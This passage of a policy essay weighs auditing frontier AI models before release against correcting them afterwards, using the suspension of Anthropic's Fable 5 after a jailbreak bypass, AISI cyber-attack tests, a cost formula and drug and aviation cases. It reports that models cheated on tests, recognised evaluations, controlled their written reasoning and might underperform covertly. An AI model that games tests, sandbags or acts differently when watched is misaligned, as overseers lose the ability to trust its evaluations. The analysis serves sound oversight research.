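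The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its set-up let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. Help Net Security also reports that a Windows security feature was disabled. These conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-defended company. However, AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

AISI published the findings on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It is unclear whether AISI's result influenced those safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in response to reassess their defences, but the warning would have been more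 useful before the launch.

### The value of a pass and of a failure

Failing a safety test can be stronger evidence of danger than passing it is of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags half of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. It will flag 140 models, 100 of them dangerous, and pass 860, of which another 100 are dangerous. A failure therefore raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 71%, while a pass lowers it only to 12%.

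Suppose that dangerous models learn to recognise the test, so that the test flags only a tenth of them. About 19% of the models that pass would then be dangerous, and a pass would be almost worthless. A failure would also be less informative, since only a third of flagged models would be dangerous. But testers can read the record of a failed run and discard false alarms. They have much less to examine when a model behaves well.

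Success reveals more than failure, especially in tests of ability. Breaking into Zero Energy shows that a model can do so under the test's conditions, whatever it believed about them, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time, or might have held back. Tests of behaviour are less conclusive whether the model behaves well or badly, because a model that recognises a simulation may act better or worse than it otherwise would.

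METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, since this suggested that the company would also notice worse misconduct. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

Astra fits part of that description. It misbehaved less than Sol in OpenAI's and Apollo's tests but did worse in AISI's supply-chain test. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, it also more often mentioned being tested, and OpenAI found it better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. Transformer reports that OpenAI admitted it probably could not catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed on purpose.

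Some evidence also supports the simpler explanation that OpenAI trained Astra to behave better. OpenAI built some of its tests only after Astra's training had finished, so the model could not have practised on them. When OpenAI counted only the replayed coding tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this comparison cannot rule out that a model recognised a test without saying so in its written reasoning. METR concluded that traditional testing before release cannot settle such questions, because the evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems.

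Evaluators who spoke to NPR in September saw limits in their tests but still valued them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to know whether results apply outside the settings tested, but he thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations are less accurate for systems of many agents than for single models. Conrad Stosz of Transluce could not say whether current evaluations were sufficient, but he considered them among the best evidence the industry has.

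They disagree more about what to do next. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use do not let anyone anticipate problems. Internal deployment partly answers this objection, because employees give a model real work before any customer has it. An outside auditor would have to see records of that work while the company was still deciding whether to release the model.

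## Whether harm can be undone after release

Doubts left by early tests of a model matter less if someone can find and correct a fault after release, before it does much harm. The main evidence on this comes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the US government forced off the market in June 2026. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

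### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners who defend important computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. But Anthropic admitted at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test, and that probably nobody could completely rule out universal jailbreaks.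 The company aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

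Anthropic says officials telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving any foreign national access without a licence, even inside the United States. The ban therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

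On 26 June the government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials trusted its users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The public had been without it for more than eighteen days, after using it for less than four.

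### Two accounts of 12 June

Both sides agree that Amazon reported a bypass, the Commerce Department imposed the controls, and Anthropic shut the models down in response. They disagree about how serious the bypass was, whether Anthropic refused to deal with it, and how far the government had approved the release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he refused. In the same article, people close to Anthropic say that officials gave the company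 no details of the threat and that it never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts of the refusal may be partly true. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 by the 2:30 p.m. deadline. But security experts cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said a fix would take weeks of research, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model within 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

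The public evidence on the seriousness of the bypass favours Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) described a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents.

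This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained in about two days, and an attacker who kept trying might have got further.

Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company said only that officials knew about the launch and did not object. Sexton points out that the officials who received Amazon's warning had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, so one part of the government may have been content with a model that another part shut down.

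The bypass was probably not the only cause. The National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anonymous sources also told Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it.

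### What changed before the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but announced no change to the underlying model. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

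In return, Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

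None of these promises settles what counts as a dangerous jailbreak. Officials could test the next model for weeks, find a narrow bypass, and still have no agreed way to decide whether it should stop the release. Anthropic is drafting a standard for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
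- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could obtain the technique

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last criterion, since Amazon found it quickly. The four named companies all sell access to frontier models, so they have an interest in a standard that rarely requires a shutdown.

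### What the case says about timing

Sexton uses the case to argue for approval by law. The shutdown followed a warning from another company rather than a systematic evaluation, and he asks whether a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order. The legal basis was also doubtful. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how people use these models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) similarly argues that powers designed for discrete transfers are an awkward fit for a continuously available service.

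A statute could have specified who decides, on what evidence and with how much notice, but it would not have removed the need for a recall. The US government had helped test Fable 5 before Amazon found the bypass, so a formally licensed model could have been in the same position on 11 June. Any approval law would therefore need rules for withdrawing approved models.

Supporters of releasing first can reply that outsiders found the fault within two days and Anthropic corrected it within three weeks, with no known harm. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is the company's own finding, though it did have a 30-day record of customer data to search.

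This reply leaves out who found the fault and who acted on it. Amazon has skilled security researchers and a chief executive who can reach the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic thought the bypass was minor and withdrew the model only when legally compelled. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, the case is poor evidence of how fast anyone would find a serious one, because a criminal who discovers a serious jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet. Nolan also reports a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

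The case can also be read as a warning about testing before launch, since Amazon found a bypass in about two days despite thousands of hours of earlier test attacks. This is less surprising given the number of users. If, to use invented figures, 200 million people can use a model and one in 100,000 of them spends an hour trying to get past its safeguards, that adds up to 2,000 hours, comparable to a large testing programme. Anthropic's earlier safeguards had a similar record. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, testers had spent over 1,700 hours on them by January 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak, but had found narrower ones.

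Testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, and nobody else had found one by 30 June, so it would be wrong to conclude that the tests failed. Anthropic had said at launch that its safeguards would not be perfect. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Irish Times it was widely agreed that "you cannot fully fix jail breaks in these models". Anthropic and the government had not agreed on which jailbreaks would justify a recall, and more hours of testing would not have settled that.

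### Hosted models and open weights

Officials could debate recalling Fable 5 only because it was a hosted model, running on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic could add a classifier, restrict access to trusted users or switch the model off. It shut the model down less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

Even a hosted model can be awkward to withdraw. Businesses may reach it through other companies' software or through automated tools their staff have forgotten. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for such businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised them to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models. A recall is complete only if every company hosting the model takes part.

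A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all these means of correction. The developer's classifiers are separate programs, so people who download the weights can run the model without them, and the developer cannot see what they ask. If the developer later publishes a safer version, nobody has to delete the old one. A government could order cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would deter casual users, but it could not reach every private copy, especially abroad.

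The value of recalling a closed model also depends on how far open models are behind it, which varies with the task. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced the findings in Amazon's report. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If K2.7's weights are also public, open models were not behind on the work that prompted the recall, and withdrawing Fable 5 did not take that ability away from attackers.

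The gap was wider for the strongest hacking abilities. In June, an administration official told Axios that no other model exceeded Mythos's level. That lead may have ended by September, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical". Astra is also a closed model, and developers of open models may take longer to catch up.

Suppose an open model matches a closed one six months after the closed model's release. If the developer withdraws the closed model after one month, attackers lose access to its capabilities for five months. If the open model arrives after one month, the withdrawal achieves nothing. A short gap also weakens the case for delaying a closed model's release, unless defenders use the extra time to repair their systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview.

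For open models, almost all the important checks have to come before the developer publishes the weights. Monitoring afterwards can warn potential victims, but it cannot correct the copies already in use. A developer could reduce the risk by hosting the model for several months first and publishing the weights only if no serious fault appeared. During those months, auditors would need to test the model without its classifiers and after attempts to train away its refusals, because some people who download it will use it that way.

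An American approval law could stop a US company from publishing dangerous weights, but not a company in China. Thomas and colleagues report that Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker guardrails.

### Harm that remains after withdrawal

Switching off a hosted model prevents further answers, but users keep the ones they already have. If an attacker used a model to find 20 flaws in a bank's software on Tuesday, withdrawing the model on Friday would leave the attacker with all 20. The bank would remain exposed until someone repaired them, and it might not know they existed. How much harm a correction prevents depends on what people have already done with the model.

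Dangerous biological knowledge would be even harder to take back, because there may be no way to fix the problem as a patch fixes software. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. It therefore had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 from the first day, even though this also blocked legitimate research. That precaution makes sense only before release, since a single successful misuse could cause irreversible harm.

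Users can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this to Claude, and Fable 5 passes suspected attempts to Opus 4.8. If someone evades that safeguard, the copy will still work after the original is withdrawn, and it may have no safeguards. A fault in a hosted model could then lead to an irreversible release if a competitor published the copy's weights.

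A recall can also make later recalls less effective. Nolan reports that after the June shutdown, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe described AI as critical infrastructure that others could unplug, and politicians elsewhere in Europe called for systems under their own control. If their countries move to models that Washington cannot switch off, or to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off, the next American recall will reach fewer users.

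## What waiting costs and what errors cost

Users lost access to Fable 5 for more than eighteen days after its withdrawal in June. A long audit before launch would also have delayed their access. Whether it is better to audit before or after deployment depends partly on how serious the drawbacks of each are.

Auditing a model before release delays any good it would do. Most people can use an older model in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement. If a new model would save a hospital ten hours of paperwork a week and the old one saves nine, a month's delay loses the hospital about four hours. Counting all of the new model's savings as lost would overstate the loss as forty hours.

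The audit may also block a model that is safe. The developer must then retrain the model, argue that it is safe or abandon it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor about seven weeks later, so a block need not last long. But the fault in that case was real, and a poorer company might have taken longer.

Audits favour large firms because much of the cost is the same whatever the firm's size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which is 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 12% for one that earns $5 million. Anthropic's framework would exempt small developers, which would avoid most of this cost but leave their models unexamined.

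A developer that waits can also fall behind its rivals. Rivals that face the same audit lose the same amount of time, but if a foreign rival faces none, customers may move to a model that nobody has checked. The audit then protects fewer people and costs the developer sales.

When an audit comes after deployment, faults can harm people before anyone detects them, and users lose the product if the developer withdraws it. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive as more businesses build on the model, so a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a faulty model after a year, which would keep it in use for longer.

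### A simple comparison

A short formula can put most of these costs together. It is only an illustration, with invented figures, and no study stands behind it.

Suppose a model has a serious fault with probability *p*, and the fault would cause harm *H* if nobody corrected it. Correction after release would prevent a share *r* of that harm. If the developer releases the model without an audit, the expected harm is:

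*p* × *H* × (1 − *r*)

An audit before release finds the fault with probability *s*, so it removes that share of the expected harm. But it delays the release by *t* months, and each month costs *D* in lost benefits. If the model is safe, the audit still raises a false alarm with probability *f*, at a cost of *L*. Assuming that a repair costs the same before and after release, auditing first is better when:

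*p* × *s* × *H* × (1 − *r*) > *D* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*

The left side is the harm the audit prevents, and the right side is what the audit costs. With the starting values in the table below, the audit prevents an expected $150 million of harm and costs $109.5 million, of which $100 million comes from delay and $9.5 million from false alarms. Auditing first is therefore better by $40.5 million. The last column shows the point at which changing each value alone would reverse this result.

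| Quantity | Starting value | Auditing later is better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault (*p*) | 5% | below about 3.7% |
| Chance that the audit finds it (*s*) | 60% | below about 44% |
| Harm without correction (*H*) | $10 billion | below $7.3 billion |
| Share of harm that later correction prevents (*r*) | 50% | above about 63.5% |
| Benefit lost per month (*D*) | $100 million | above about $140 million |
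| Delay (*t*) | 1 month | above about 1.4 months |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 5% | above about 26% |
| Cost of a false alarm (*L*) | $200 million | above about $1.05 billion |

The length of the audit matters more here than its false alarms, because the audit delays every model but falsely flags only a few. On these figures, a 30-day delay is worthwhile. A 90-day delay, the period of government access in the May draft of Trump's order, would cost about $300 million to prevent $150 million of harm. However, access does not always delay release by its full length, since testers can work while the developer finishes the product.

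The value of *r* depends on the kind of release and the kind of harm. It is close to zero for a dangerous model with published weights, so the audit would prevent $300 million of expected harm. For bad medical advice from a hosted chatbot, *r* might be 90%, so the audit would prevent only $30 million of expected harm, well below its cost. The same company could therefore have good reason to audit one release before deployment and another after.

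### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission from this calculation is the possibility of catastrophe. Suppose a fault could cause $1 trillion of irreversible harm. With the other values unchanged, auditing first would be worthwhile if the chance of such a fault were above about 1 in 5,500. But nobody can say with confidence whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000, which would justify auditing first, or 1 in 100,000, which would not.

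Averages are also a poor guide to such risks. The formula treats a certain loss of $100 million as equal to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. Most people would probably pay more to avoid the second, because society can absorb a loss of $100 million but may not recover from a loss of $1 trillion.

The formula also leaves out what people learn from using a model, which is a reason to release earlier. An audit that ends in approval delays this learning by only a month or so, but one that blocks a safe model could prevent it altogether. False alarms may therefore do more harm than the table shows.

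Another problem is that the formula uses one value of *r* for every fault. An audit that mostly finds obvious faults is worth less than it seems, because users would have found many of them quickly anyway. A test for help with biological weapons is worth more than it seems, because ordinary users are unlikely to look for that ability.

Finally, *p* may depend on the rule itself. A developer that expects a strict audit has a reason to build the model more carefully, which would make faults rarer before the audit, while one that expects an easy pass might take less care.

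### New medicines after 1962

Economists have measured some of these costs for medicines. In 1962, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked; they already had to prove that it was safe. The law also removed a 180-day limit on decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether patients had gained from the change.

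Peltzman first estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of drugs with a new active ingredient from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced about 16. They had introduced 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

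This decline would have been good for patients if the missing drugs were mostly useless. To test that, Peltzman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay for a product and what they do pay. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for the drugs should have dropped once doctors gained experience with them, but it hardly dropped.

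He also checked ratings by the American Medical Association's experts, who rated 20% of the drugs introduced in 1960–62 as unproven or poor value compared with alternatives, but just under 10% of those introduced in 1964–70. The fall suggests that the law kept out some bad drugs, but Peltzman thought it could be due to chance. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results.

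He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached the market, and about $50 million from weaker price competition. Using the experts' ratings, he estimated the saving on ineffective drugs at $139 million a year, or $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing them. The net loss was like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

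A quota would block good and bad products at the same rate. If an AI audit did that, with *s* and *f* both at 5%, it would prevent only $12.5 million of harm in the example above but still cost $109.5 million. An audit that does not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones is therefore worse than no audit, even if it stops some dangerous models.

Peltzman's result depends on some contestable steps. His equation used only 15 years of data. It could not separate the law's effect from that of the thalidomide scandal, in which a drug caused birth defects in Europe, and which might have made companies more cautious even without the law. His two ways of measuring how buyers responded to price gave answers that differed tenfold, and he used the midpoint.

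The paper also leaves out most of the effect on safety, although Peltzman reported that a separate analysis of unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the net loss larger. The earlier law already required a test of safety, and the FDA had used it to keep thalidomide off the US market, so the paper measures the cost of adding a test of usefulness. The proposals for auditing AI before release address danger, and none would require a developer to prove that its model is useful.

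The drug law may have favoured large firms. Peltzman estimated that it doubled the research cost of each new drug and delayed returns by at least two years. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that regulation was a major reason for higher costs and risks, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

*Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent working paper, finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020. Regulators still required large trials before the public could get them, so the finding is a reason to make audits quick rather than skip them.

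### How strict a test should be

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that does not work or by rejecting one that does. Researchers usually design a trial so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the approval threshold that would minimise the total expected harm from both errors.

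Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier working paper of the same title. Let α be the chance that an ineffective drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails. If there are *N* patients and the drug is equally likely to work or not, the expected harm after the trial is:

½ × *N* × (α*c*₁ + β*c*₂)

Here *c*₁ is the harm that an ineffective drug does to each patient through side effects, and *c*₂ is the harm to each patient of going without an effective one. The calculation also includes harm during the trial, because some participants take an ineffective drug and a larger trial makes everyone else wait longer for an effective one.

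Montazerhodjat and Lo took both figures from US data on the burden of disease, on a scale where death is 1. They set *c*₁, the harm from side effects, at 0.07 for all drugs. They set *c*₂, the harm from missing a good drug, at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, about ten times *c*₁, and at 0.05 for prostate cancer, slightly less than *c*₁.

In the published article, the best threshold was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the best threshold was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. If the assumptions are right, the FDA was too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

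Those assumptions strongly affect the result. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raised the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60%, the best threshold rose from 27.9% to 51.2%, so more than half of ineffective drugs would pass. Using one figure for side effects is also crude, since a new drug may be far more toxic than the average treatment. The calculation also doesn't count the difficulty doctors would have picking out the good drugs if many ineffective ones passed.

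Politics also makes it hard to balance the two errors. Patients harmed by a bad drug can complain to Congress, but patients who would have benefited from a rejected drug may never know it existed. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too strict. The Cato Institute's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers for earlier studies that tried to weigh the two errors against each other.

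The general principle applies to AI. An auditor should accept more false alarms when testing for help with biological weapons than when testing for rude answers, because a missed fault would do much more harm. But no one has data on AI harms comparable to the burden-of-disease figures.

Drug regulators can also draw on earlier trials when they estimate whether a drug will work. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the FDA's description of such estimates as pre-study information rather than subjective belief. There may be little such information for a new kind of AI model, so *p* would be closer to a guess.

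Medicines also differ from frontier AI in who takes the risk. A person dying of pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a drug that will probably fail, because they bear most of the consequences. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack did not choose to use the model. Some users also try hard to make a model dangerous, which patients do not normally do with their medicine.

The delays also differ in length. Companies replace frontier models within months, so a two-year audit would amount to a ban. A 30-day audit would cost far less than the delays Peltzman studied, so his figures can't be used to estimate its cost.

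### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft before they can carry passengers. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the shared cause of the two 737 MAX crashes. Flight-control software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the plane meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the pilots could not overcome the software.

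Boeing's own staff had done part of the safety checking. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* explains that the FAA lets companies such as Boeing carry out checks that the agency would otherwise do. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the staff were not independent enough of Boeing under this arrangement.

According to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes hindered* (2021), the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process's limits led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House committee also blamed production pressure at Boeing and attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture.

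The FAA had practical reasons to delegate. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the second crash. An AI regulator could also be tempted to delegate audits to developers, whose staff know the model best and could finish sooner.

Suppose delegation cut the delay from a month to half a month. By the formula's rough estimate, society would benefit in the original example if the chance of finding a fault, initially 60%, stayed above 40%. If nobody could correct the harm after release, the chance would have to stay above 50%. But it may fall well below these levels without anyone outside the company knowing, as long as the paperwork is in order.

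Checks also failed after the planes entered service. The day before the first crash, the same plane had the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings but did not mention this remedy, so the next crew did not have information that could have helped them.

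The MAX stayed in service after the first crash. Grounding it at once would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight, or 45% of those who died in the two crashes, so *r* in the formula could have been at most 0.45 by then. Shepardson (2021) reports in *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX* that the eventual grounding lasted 20 months. The late discovery therefore also cost airlines a lot of money.

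This case suggests that approval provides little assurance when the approver does not understand the product and relies on people who work for its maker. It is weaker evidence against approval in advance generally, because crashes are visible but few people hear about the faults that certification forces manufacturers to fix. Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* acknowledges that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record.

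Aircraft are easier to investigate than AI models. A crash leaves wreckage and flight data, and engineers could trace the two 737 MAX crashes to a sensor and a known piece of software. Developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. But a hosted model is easier to correct than an aircraft. Fable 5 returned to service in less than three weeks, while the MAX took 20 months.

The closest parallel between aviation and AI may be how both industries update their products. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and the agency approved it by amending the existing certificate. AI developers similarly add tools and functions to models that auditors have already examined, and a single addition can be very dangerous, as MCAS was on the MAX.

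## Whether auditors and standards must exist before audits are required

The FAA had certified aircraft for decades before the 737 MAX, and it still relied on Boeing's staff because it was short of engineers. AI regulators would start with fewer experts and hardly any agreed standards. A government that wants AI audits therefore has to choose between building up the auditing profession first and requiring audits first, hoping that auditors will appear to meet the demand.

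People who want standards first argue that requiring audits without them would produce only paperwork, because auditors could pass almost any system and the public would then trust those systems too much. Others want the requirement first, arguing that nobody will train as an AI auditor, or pay for one, until the law requires audits.

NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises comments it received from US groups and companies on both sides of this question. HRPA, a human resources association, opposed compulsory audits of hiring tools because "mature, auditable, and accepted standards" for measuring bias did not yet exist. TechNet, a technology trade group, called a mandate premature, and the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. On the other side, Protofect, another commenter, wrote that companies have few incentives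 to commission outside audits unless the law, their clients or their partners demand them. Farley, also a commenter, argued that if the market has any effect, it probably rewards lax audits. GovAI, a research centre, wanted developers of foundation models to undergo outside audits before and after deployment.

Several of the groups that called audits premature represent companies that would have to pay for them, but they were right that standards were missing. However, none of the objections NTIA quotes specifies how mature the standards would have to be, so the same groups could repeat them every year. NTIA favoured requiring independent evaluations "where warranted" and thought governments could keep the cost manageable, for example by having one board develop audit standards for many industries.

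### Starting with imperfect rules

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagrees both with people who want to delay AI development until risk management is mature and with people who want to delay regulation until then. He thinks maturity could take decades, as it has in other industries.

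His comparison with nuclear power explains why. The US nuclear regulator can quantify risk partly because it concentrates on one kind of failure, damage to the reactor core. To assess whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, an expert would need to know which steps a model makes easier, for which weapons, for which people and by how much. These questions are about future models, so nobody can study past cases, and solid answers may come only after a dangerous model exists.

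Karnofsky proposes that companies develop risk practices the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing its faults and revising it. His example is Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company called exploratory. It listed the capabilities the company would test for and the precautions that might follow. He suggests that critics should worry less about how rigorous such documents are and more about how often companies revise them, and whether the companies eventually resolve the open questions the documents list.

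This argument supports early practice more than early law. Karnofsky warns that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived. A company can rewrite its framework in a few weeks, while a legislature may take years to correct a statute. His approach suits a law that requires audits but leaves the methods to rules that officials can change quickly.

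### New York City's hiring audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The research institute Data & Society called it one of the first laws in the world to mandate an independent bias audit. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes how the city worked out the details after passing the law and needed a second round of rule-making.

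The rules require a simple calculation called the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although the employer might still be breaking laws against discrimination.

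For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures do not mean that more than 370 employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool fits that description. An employer with no report may have ignored the law, used no such tool, or decided that its tool fell outside the definition. Outsiders could not tell which, and that is what the title refers to.

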